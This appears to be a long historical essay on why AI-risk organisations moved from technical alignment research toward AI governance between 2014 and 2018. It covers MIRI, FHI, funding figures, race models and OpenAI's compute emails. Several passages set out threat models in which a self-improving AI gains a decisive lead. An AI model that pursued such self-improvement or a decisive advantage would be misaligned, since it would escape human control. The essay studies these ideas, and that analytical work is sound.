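# Why AI-Risk Strategy Turned Toward Governance in the Mid-2010s: The Competing Explanations

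## AI-risk groups and their plans before 2014

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe through accident, misuse or conflict. A small network of researchers and donors took up the problem in the 2000s. Until about 2014, most of them thought the solution was technical research to work out how to build a safe machine before anybody built a dangerous one. From then until about 2018, people and funders in the same network, joined by many newcomers, put growing effort into laws, institutions and international agreements. The competing explanations for this turn are changed beliefs about who would build advanced AI, public successes in deep learning (the training of large layered networks on data), a wish for mainstream credibility, new philanthropic money, and organisers who took opportunities as they arose.

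### Technical research and governance

Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers intend. AI governance means the laws, institutions, norms and agreements that shape how people develop and use AI, and the study of them. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, divides the options for donors in the same way, into research on making systems robust, predictable and aligned in their goals, and research in law, ethics, economics and policy.

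Some early alignment research was very abstract. One example is probabilistic metamathematics, which the mathematician Paul Christiano was developing in 2013 and which grew out of a November 2012 workshop, according to participants in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). A program that rewrites its own code has to judge whether its successor, which reasons much as it does, will reason soundly. This is difficult because a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Christiano's approach replaced truth and falsehood with probabilities. If the system's probability for a statement lies strictly between two fractions, the system is certain that it does, so it can hold nearly exact beliefs about its own beliefs.

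One example of governance is an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until its builders understand it far better. MIRI (2024) made such an agreement its policy objective more than twenty years after its founding, following a long period of working on other things.

### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, is the oldest of the groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay stable as it improves itself.

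The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-run prospects, including threats other than AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which launched in 2013, had a similarly wide remit. The Future of Life Institute, from 2014, mainly held conferences, organised open letters and gave out research grants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, later became a large funder of the field.

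Many of these people knew one another through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, published a list of the movement's four focus areas: poverty, animal suffering, the long-term future (which included AI risk), and the growth of effective altruism. He later moved to Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave money to MIRI and helped found both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. Because so few people were involved, a change of mind in one organisation could spread quickly to the others.

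### The small-team scenario

The preference for technical work rested on a picture of how general AI would arrive. Yudkowsky described it in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, parts of which a listener typed up as *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, and used a borrowed phrase for it, a "brain in a box in a basement." In this picture, a programming team much like the small ones already working on general AI finds some deep new insights, combines them with published science, and sets out to build a program that can reprogram itself. An earlier version of the idea appears in *The Plan to Singularity*, where a note written after the institute's founding in July 2000 describes a private research team designing a "seed AI", a first program from which the rest would grow.

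Yudkowsky guessed that the team would need about ten insights, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred, each comparable to the theory of causality in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work. He based this on a comparison of what cognitive science already seemed to understand with what it did not. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be very long, because human DNA comes to only about 750 megabytes, most of it in his view junk. He admitted that the number was an intuition, and moments earlier he had put the insights behind the brain at a thousand. The estimate matters for strategy because it implies that the obstacle was a lack of ideas. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) likewise suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new ideas, and that the steady growth of computing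 power would not solve it. Yudkowsky did not expect data to be a bottleneck either. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from the blog debate with Hanson, he expected a well-designed mind to learn enough at first from a small pool of programmers who taught it.

The next step is self-improvement. A program that can do AI research can improve its own design, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues granted that returns may diminish because the easiest improvements come first, but they still expected a fast pace. If software was the last missing piece, there might be enough spare hardware by the time somebody wrote it to run many copies at high speed. In the debate, Yudkowsky held up his laptop and said it ran at two billion cycles a second, compared with about two hundred for a neuron. If a machine did the brain's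 work a million times faster, a subjective year would take about 31 seconds.

In the scenario, one project then gains a decisive lead. Yudkowsky drew an analogy to the split between humans and chimpanzees. The two have nearly the same brain areas, and five million years is too short for evolution to have built much complex new machinery, yet chimpanzees don't take part in the economy or lead any branch of science. He expected one AI project to cross a similar threshold while everyone else kept thinking with brains they could not modify. He conceded that he was reasoning from a single case.

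If the first such program decides the outcome, its goals have to be right before anyone switches it on, so the scenario includes a safe design prepared in advance. At the 2013 meeting with Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making a careless project's AI safe by handing over a set of results thirty years later. He thought the builders would have to work with safety in mind from the ground up. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose architecture differs from that of a program written to solve a problem with as little design effort as possible. Two others at the meeting, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist, were not persuaded. Steinhardt saw a sliding scale in which the more technical safety work people did, the later in development they could add its results. Building safety in from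 the start would need the least technical work but much more outreach to persuade the builders.

Hanson disputed the first step. In blog posts of November 2008, which he and Yudkowsky reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the key insights years before his rivals, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced none of them. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few large insights and thousands of small ones, which accumulate across a big community of builders and users.

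Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that intelligence did not seem to him to be made of many small pieces. He said the body has one heart, not a hundred little ones. The evidence at the time could not settle the disagreement, but the two positions have different consequences for policy. Hanson's list of things that keep one competitor from dominating a market includes information leaks, shared standards and antitrust action, and governments have some influence over all of these.

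### What the scenario left for governments to do

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the world's states, to act in a certain way, and it usually takes decades. He thought raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, but vastly easier than getting a global political change. More important, a majoritarian strategy fails if a single defector can cause a global catastrophe, and if small teams can build AI, any competent basement project could be that defector.

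A regulator would also have trouble finding that project, because it needs no large factory and depends on a few ideas that its builders have reason to hide. Yudkowsky told the audience in 2011 that the Singularity Institute itself planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned in 2010 that the first AI able to do AI research might reach superintelligence before policy-makers could develop safety measures. They also expected a restrictive global treaty to be difficult to enforce, because AI promised such large benefits and such an advantage to whoever had it. Finally, everything depended on a proof or near-proof that a program's goals survive its own rewriting. This was mathematical work that a government could fund but otherwise do little to help.

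Yudkowsky also did not expect a state to build AI. As far as he could tell, government attempts to develop it had produced nothing. He was "not very afraid of the government" because he thought the problem required a few well-chosen researchers with freedom to explore, while states could offer large staffs and large computers. He said that this might change over the next few decades, and that governments do well when they fund long-term research.

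People working on AI risk had thought about governments before 2014, but most had concluded that there were better uses for a very small budget. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky allowed that legislation could help if no sharp jump in intelligence came. The sensible aim would then be to make most AIs friendly, and laws could, for instance, require researchers to report their safety strategies publicly. Yudkowsky and colleagues' 2010 list of research topics included methods for international cooperation and for avoiding an arms race in which the least careful competitor wins. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the view that the United States would not prevent the development of advanced AI, because a foreign power might then create it first.

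### The size of the field around 2012 and 2013

MIRI and FHI did almost all the AI safety work in 2014 and spent only $1.75 million between them, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The money was split roughly equally between MIRI's technical research and FHI, which worked mostly on "macrostrategy", the study of large-scale choices about humanity's future. The figures begin in 2014, so they are only a rough guide to 2012 and 2013, and they leave out people who worked on near-term AI policy or on the reliability of software for other reasons.

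The groups also had few staff. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) describes the institute as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, which was fair if we exclude FHI, whose remit was broader. With an extra $500,000 a year, the institute hoped to hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme for gifted young mathematicians and offer some prizes. In October 2013, three people handled all of MIRI's administration and workshops. At the end of 2016, after several years of growth, AI Impacts counted only seven research fellows at MIRI, which was still the largest technical safety group.

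The technical plan was also only part of the institute's work. MIRI now describes its main activity from about 2006 to 2012 as building communities concerned with existential risk and with clear thinking, and documents from the time support this. The 2011 plan puts open problems in Friendly AI theory first among its strategies, but its priorities for the next year include fundraising, outreach, Yudkowsky's books on rationality and a conference with about a thousand attendees. Yudkowsky was still looking for people who might one day form a Friendly AI team, and he planned to attend a conference at Google in 2011 partly to meet them, according to notes from Open Philanthropy (2011). In an interview with GiveWell (2011), Tallinn said he wanted the institute to try to build tools for the problem, which he thought clearly more valuable than awareness of it. MIRI made mathematical research its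 main activity only at the beginning of 2013, partly because FHI and newer groups had taken over strategy, community-building and rationality training.

### Chronology, 2012 to 2018

Most of these dates come from *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2012 | Victory of AlexNet, a deep neural network, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest |
| April 2013 | MIRI's announcement of a shift from outreach to mathematical research |
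| July 2013 | Launch of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| January 2014 | Google's purchase of DeepMind, a London AI company |
| Spring 2014 | Founding of the Future of Life Institute |
| Summer 2014 | Publication of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico; open letter on AI research priorities |
| July 2015 | First Future of Life Institute research grants, with money from Elon Musk |
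| December 2015 | Announcement of OpenAI, a new AI laboratory |
| March 2016 | Victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy's announcement that AI risk is a major priority |
| June 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a technical research agenda |
| September 2016 | Announcement of the Partnership on AI, an industry body |
| October 2016 | Two White House reports on AI |
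| January 2017 | Asilomar conference and the Asilomar AI Principles |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy's grant to the UCLA School of Law for work on AI governance |
| June 2017 | Career guide to AI policy and strategy from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers adviser |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy's grant to Yale for research on the global politics of AI |
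| Late 2017 | Launch of FHI's Governance of AI Program |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter |
| November 2018 | MIRI's policy of keeping most of its research private |

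## What the turn consisted of, and how to test an explanation of it

The turn toward governance was mainly a change in jobs and budgets. Organisations concerned with AI risk created governance posts and programmes. Funders made grants for this work, researchers wrote agendas for it, and careers advisers began to recommend it. These changes can be counted, so they define the turn better than a change of mood or opinion would.

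There were few signs of the turn at first. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the launch of the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, an FHI project, to around 2015, and that of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, to the end of that year. In June 2016 the White House science office co-sponsored a public workshop on AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University. Jobs devoted to governance came later. FHI started its Governance of AI Program at the end of 2017, and in 2018 its co-director, Allan Dafoe, published a research agenda for the field.

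Career advice changed at about the same time. In the 80,000 Hours podcast *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) asked who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy, and whether the world needed a treaty to prevent an arms race. In the same month, Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* listed nearly every place that did serious policy research on advanced AI. The list, which 80,000 Hours has since updated, has only eight entries, three of them AI laboratories. Brundage guessed that less than 10% of all work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. The rest, mostly on matters such as driverless cars and drones, was growing faster. A count of all AI policy work would therefore show a much bigger expansion, most of it unrelated to AI risk.

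### Growth, share and displacement

Governance work could grow without taking a larger share of the field, and its share could rise without anyone giving up technical research. Sebastian Farquhar's spending estimates, which AI Impacts reposted in 2017, allow a rough check. His original article, on the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) blog, includes a table of spending by type of work. The figures below are in millions of dollars, with shares calculated from them.

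| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.26 or more |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |
| Strategy as a share of the total | 46% | 28% | 23% | 24% |

Spending on strategy nearly doubled in two years, but technical spending grew almost fivefold, so strategy's share fell by half. The 2017 column is a very loose guess, and elsewhere in the article Farquhar gives a total of $10.5 million for that year.

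The fall in share does not depend on any one doubtful number. Farquhar's text says that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, while his table implies 61%. If the lower figure is right, strategy's share in 2016 was only about 18%. His estimates for industry are also rough, because he guessed how much time individual researchers gave to safety and assumed that each cost a company $300,000. In his figures, a researcher who left a non-profit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much without doing more work. If we leave industry out, strategy's share still falls, from 46% in 2014 to 36% in 2015 and 30% in 2016.

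A bigger problem is that "strategy" in 2014 meant mostly FHI's macrostrategy, which is broader than governance. To take a hypothetical case, if governance made up a quarter of strategy spending in 2014 and three quarters in 2016, its share of the whole field would have risen from 11% to 17% even as strategy's share fell. So the table is good evidence that strategy did not gain ground on technical research, but weaker evidence about governance itself.

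People in the field at the time thought non-technical work was falling behind. Farquhar wrote that its funding had not kept up, probably because it is harder to say how to train for it. Brundage described dramatic growth in the number of technical researchers and called policy and strategy relatively more neglected. An undated 80,000 Hours career profile, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, estimates that there were perhaps 20 to 50 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with a handful who worked on strategy or long-term policy. Brundage and 80,000 Hours were trying to recruit people, so they had reason to stress the shortage, but their impression matches the spending figures.

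Governance's share may have grown soon afterwards. In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, opened with a five-year grant of $55 million. The grant averaged $11 million a year, more than Farquhar had forecast for the entire field in 2017.

The claim that people abandoned technical work is false for the field as a whole. *Timeline of AI safety* even describes 2014 as the year effort shifted toward a technical agenda. In August 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and by the end of that year DeepMind probably had three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had joined very recently. Some individuals may have moved from technical work to policy, but technical work was growing quickly at the same time.

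### Governance thinking before 2015

One could object that there was no turn, because there is a good deal of evidence that people worried about AI risk had already been thinking about governments and treaties for years.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011), writing when Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, compared a race to build advanced AI with the race to build nuclear weapons. A lead of a few months might matter far more with AI, since a state whose machines sped up its research could end up many generations of technology ahead. States would therefore gain more from arms control for AI than they had from nuclear arms control, but they would find it harder. Without rare materials or specialised equipment to look for, inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout a country. Punishment might also fail, because a state that cheated successfully could be too strong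 to punish.

Muehlhauser's 2012 series *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists 25 strategic questions. One is how to reduce the risk of an arms race, and another is how AI safety researchers should deal with governments and corporations. A third is which topics are safe to discuss in public, and Muehlhauser gives government intervention as a possible example of an unsafe one. Most of the others concern forecasting, fundraising, recruitment and the design of safe AI.

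A year later, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled the race mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, if a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the teams settle at a disaster risk of 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero, but if their enmity stays the same and they learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises to 67%. The remedies that follow from the model, such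 as building trust between nations and merging rival projects, are matters of governance, and Armstrong and colleagues ended by suggesting that the model might help in regulating AI.

Bostrom discussed the same race in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for an online reading group in March 2015, he argued that collaboration would bring more safety, slower progress and a fairer division of the benefits. He also proposed a "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage, who was already using the phrase "AI governance", replied in the same notes that the model was probably too simple, since researchers who care about safety, or customers who reward it, might make safer firms more competitive.

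People already knew about AI governance before 2015, but it was nobody's main job. They wrote an occasional paper or book chapter on it while also working on many other things, and there was no dedicated programme to join and no published advice on how to enter the field. The objection therefore narrows what needs explaining to why organisations began to staff and fund questions they already knew about.

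The subject also broadened. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe described AI governance as being about how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI. He distinguished three views of that transition. In the first, which most of the earlier writing had adopted, one or a few AI agents have abilities far beyond those of humans. In the second, there is an "ecology" of many systems, some more like services or companies than agents. In the third, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and even mundane versions could change wages, surveillance and military power.

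If AI resembles electricity, some of its dangers have no obvious culprit. Dafoe called these structural risks, as distinct from misuse, where somebody uses AI unethically, and accidents, which a developer could in principle have foreseen. He compared them to the effects of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change without any one person being to blame. With AI, better sensors might let one nuclear power find another's hidden weapons, which could tempt it to strike first. Fierce economic competition might also push countries and companies to give up privacy or equality. The race model does not cover most of these risks.

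Dafoe also thought that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research lies outside the answers it produces, in things like trained people, useful contacts and credibility with decision-makers. His example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but the negotiations depended on details that no early plan could have contained, including espionage, the bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities involved. On this view, a field should train experts well before anybody knows what they will have to negotiate. The argument is reasonable, but Dafoe had helped to build such a field and had an interest in the conclusion. It also dates from 2020, so we can't assume that people who entered governance in 2015 had the same aims.

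### When the turn began

The choice of starting date favours some explanations over others. If the turn began in 2014, with *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute, then Elon Musk's research grants, Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk a priority and AlphaGo's victory came too late to start it. Google's purchase of DeepMind, Bostrom's arguments and earlier successes in deep learning, such as AlexNet, remain possible causes. But not much governance work began in 2014, and strategy spending rose by only 16% the next year.

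A start in 2015 or 2016 fits explanations that depend on credibility or money, because the Puerto Rico conference and its open letter, the first large grants and the two new British centres all date from those years. OpenAI was also founded then, which gave people a more definite idea of who might build advanced AI.

If we date the turn from the first programmes whose main purpose was governance, it began in 2017 or 2018. Nearly every proposed cause had happened by then, so that date rules out almost none of them. The counts suggest that the turn began gradually in 2015 and 2016 and became a recognisable field from 2017. A good explanation should account for the delay as well as the growth.

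A coarser periodisation divides the history of AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the main ideas. The second was a mobilisation that included OpenAI, DeepMind's safety team and the growth of Open Philanthropy. In the third, which started around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, AI safety began to affect national politics, with open letters, summits and government institutes. The boundaries are a little arbitrary, but the scheme is a useful corrective because it places the turn within a mobilisation that also enlarged technical research, which matches the spending figures. It doesn't explain why some of the new effort went into governance.

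### Timing, direction and contrast

A proposed cause passes the timing test if it came before the change it is supposed to explain. AlphaGo's victory in 2016, for example, cannot explain the open letter of January 2015. But published dates are often late. In a later review of its governance grants, Open Philanthropy remarked that it had described its technical priorities before but had not yet said much about governance. Dating its interest from its public statements would place it years too late. People also act on what they expect, and an organiser may apply for money that a donor has only hinted at. The test therefore works best against sudden, unexpected causes.

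The direction test is whether a cause explains more governance work in particular, or only more AI-risk work of every kind. Musk's money, for example, paid for most of the academic technical research in Farquhar's table, and some of it also went to FHI's strategy centre. A cause like this explains why the whole field grew, but not how the work was divided between governance and technical research. To pass the test, an explanation has to identify something that made governance look more useful than before, or easier to do, compared with technical research.

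Dafoe's essay contains one candidate explanation, a change in how people expected AI to develop. If a machine may soon improve itself rapidly and gain a decisive advantage, it makes sense to concentrate on AI safety and on the few groups most likely to build that machine. If AI's effects will be spread over many systems and many years, existing institutions will do more to shape the outcome, so it makes sense to study them. A move from the first expectation to the second would favour governance specifically. It explains the turn only if people actually changed their minds in this way, and early enough to have caused it.

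The contrast test compares groups exposed to the same possible cause. MIRI and FHI both saw AlphaGo win, but FHI opened a governance programme the following year while MIRI kept to technical research, so the match was not enough by itself. It might still have mattered in combination with something FHI had and MIRI lacked, such as a broader remit or more confidence in governments. Because there were so few organisations, and they already differed in many ways, the test can show that a cause was insufficient alone but can seldom identify what else was needed.

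Another comparison is with people who worked on AI governance but did not focus on catastrophe. Open Philanthropy noted that relatively few people in the field shared its focus on transformative AI, its term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It found this understandable because such problems are speculative and further off than most people plan for. Many of these people had followed the same news about deep learning as those worried about catastrophe, and had gone to work on nearer problems. So public progress in AI could draw people into policy without making them worry about catastrophe. To explain why people who already worried about catastrophe turned to policy, we need some further belief in addition to that progress.

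A cause can start a change, enlarge it or steer it, and the tests apply differently in each case. Farquhar recorded that in early 2017 the members of the Yale team on the global politics of AI were working mostly for little or no pay. Open Philanthropy's grant came that July, so it cannot have started the team's work, but it could have enlarged it a great deal. The existence of one project before its grant therefore doesn't rule out money as a cause of the turn. Career advice is more likely to steer a change, because a reader of Brundage's guide probably cared about AI risk already and was deciding what to do about it.

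Timing is the decisive test for a cause that starts a change, but a cause that enlarges the change can arrive halfway through. A cause that steers the change must above all pass the direction test, which it can do without adding anyone to the field.

### How much a founder's own account is worth

Much of the evidence about motive comes from what the people involved said in interviews, blog posts and announcements. One way to weigh it is with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if a rival is true instead.

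Suppose, for illustration, that a founder's own account would be 70% likely to mention some factor, such as a large grant, if an explanation were true, and 20% likely if a rival were true. If the account mentions the grant, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 to 0.20, or 3.5. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.30 to 0.80, or about 0.38. Someone who began with even odds would become about 78% confident in the explanation after a mention and about 27% confident after an omission, so an omission counts against the explanation but does not refute it.

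These numbers assume that the founder mentions the grant mainly because it mattered, but founders often mention grants because funders expect thanks. If a founder would mention the grant 60% of the time even when it had made no difference, a mention has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 and moves even odds to 54%. Silence about an embarrassing motive is also weak evidence that the motive was absent. A founder who chose governance partly to look respectable might admit it 10% of the time, while a founder with no such motive might claim it 5% of the time. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 and moves even odds only to about 49%.

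Adding more accounts helps less than it seems to. If two mentions were independent and each had a ratio of 3.5, their combined ratio would be about 12. But the people involved knew one another and read one another's posts, so a second account may only repeat the first. Memoirists also know which decisions worked out, and tend to remember having had good reasons for those. People whose projects failed seldom write memoirs.

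A sincere public justification may still not explain why something happened when it did. Brundage gave three reasons for urgency in 2017: policies take a long time to put in place, some questions are easier to settle before interests become entrenched, and nobody knows when particular capabilities will arrive. All three were just as true in 2012. Job advertisements, budgets and notes of private meetings are usually better evidence, because people wrote them before knowing the outcome, for readers who had to act on them.

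## Changed beliefs about who would build advanced AI

Yudkowsky's 2008 case against political strategies depended on the small-team scenario. If advanced AI needs warehouses full of processors and billions of dollars, its builders will be few and hard to hide, and laws and agreements look more promising. One explanation of the turn toward governance is that people worried about AI risk moved from the small-team scenario to the large-laboratory picture, in which advanced AI comes from a few well-funded and visible companies or state projects.

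The explanation has four premises:

1. Strategists came to expect that advanced AI would need great amounts of money and of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems.
2. Only a few developers could therefore build it, and outsiders would be able to see who they were.
3. Governments can regulate a few visible developers, or bargain with them.
4. Strategists drew this inference at the time and acted on it.

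The argument could be a good reason to work on governance but a bad explanation of the turn, because people may have put it together only afterwards. It also combines beliefs that need not go together. A large company might lead because it hires the best researchers, even if compute is cheap, and a machine that costs billions might still improve suddenly. So it helps to ask separately when people came to think that large companies would lead, that compute was the main bottleneck, and that progress would be gradual.

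### Large companies as the expected builders

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which wanted to build general AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the price at $500 million. By the following year, at least some people close to the subject expected Google to build it first. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of documents from the later legal dispute between the two men. Altman, Musk and their co-founders announced OpenAI in December 2015.

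In May 2016, Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, listed the heavily funded laboratories of the time: DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook AI Research, Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley, the start-up Vicarious, and OpenAI, whose funders had committed $1 billion. He had never accepted the small-team plan, so the list is not evidence that he changed his mind. He used it to warn that forecasters who extrapolated from past progress might overlook how much money and talent had recently entered the field. That warning was about how soon advanced AI would arrive, and had little bearing on who could regulate it.

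The belief that large companies would lead fits the timing of the turn toward governance. People held it by 2015, when the first small strategy centres opened, and well before the governance programmes of 2017. It explains less well why people chose governance, because it also gave them reasons to do other kinds of work. Altman considered whether anyone could halt AI, dismissed the idea and helped found a rival laboratory. Technical researchers who knew which companies were likely to build advanced AI had a reason to work on safety inside them. MIRI wrote in 2017 that general AI might come from a startup or a multinational project, and it kept to technical research anyway.

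### Compute as the main bottleneck

OpenAI set out to compete with Google before its leaders thought compute was decisive. In a February 2016 email to Musk, Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, wrote that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing (OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*). He added that computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell. He thought large computing clusters were worth having but mattered less than the top people who produce ideas. His view of the obstacle was close to Yudkowsky's, but he worked at a laboratory with a billion dollars in pledges.

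Sixteen months later he had changed his mind. In June 2017 he explained that a big cluster had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at once. It could not make a single large experiment finish sooner, and he attributed 95% of progress to big experiments that finish quickly, so an academic group could compete with Google. New techniques now let researchers spread one experiment over hundreds of processors and run one a hundred times bigger in about the same time. As a result, he said, the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown ten- to a hundredfold.

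In July he went further, writing that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that take seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments. How much a machine can compute in that time therefore limits what they can discover, much as the size of a particle accelerator limits physics. OpenAI still lacked several key ideas, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware. He thought general AI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000.

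These emails are better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed than of what general AI costs. In the same message, Sutskever forecast that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish while it was fighting Musk in court, and it had an interest in showing that it could not have stayed a pure non-profit. OpenAI (2024) recalled in an earlier post about the dispute, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had planned in late 2015 to raise $100 million, and that the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. The emails confirm a large change of view in 2017, but they date from the middle of the year, and the $10 billion was a total for hardware, not a yearly figure.

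In the published emails, nobody treated the new costs as a reason for regulation. Sutskever wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage", and Musk asked for the cheapest way to ensure compute was not a constraint. They came closest to discussing governance on 21 July, after Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Brockman replied with a path for OpenAI: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a company with its own hardware from 2018, and then, at some unknown date, a government project. He expected the state to matter as an owner or sponsor of AI rather than as its regulator.

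The trend became public on 16 May 2018, when OpenAI published *AI and compute*, which measures training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. AlexNet, for example, trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. OpenAI assumed that it used a third of their theoretical speed, which gives about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program from DeepMind, used some 300,000 times as much. OpenAI calculated from such estimates that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. It would have grown only sevenfold over the whole period if it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law. Individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a 300,000-fold increase.

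OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually. The hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Starting from $5 million, spending that grew tenfold each year would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, though cheaper chips could delay this. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) called the growth astoundingly fast and considered what would follow if it continued.

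The growth in compute slowed almost at once. A critique titled *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counts less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, where the trend implied about ten. From 2012 to 2022, compute doubled about every 5.7 months, which is still more than a fourfold increase each year, compared with about 1.4-fold under Moore's law. OpenAI's trend was therefore a poor forecast of the next few years, but the first premise depends only on the leading systems becoming much more expensive, and the slower rate is enough for that.

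The policy advice that came with the analysis fits the explanation less well. OpenAI called for work on safety and malicious use, and in a later addendum recommended more funding for academic AI research, some of which was becoming expensive. That funding would help more groups work near the frontier rather than help a government control the few already there.

Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, held the stronger view that scale matters more than clever new methods, which he set out in a long, unpublished memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the memo listed about seven things that matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions that keep the calculations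 numerically stable.

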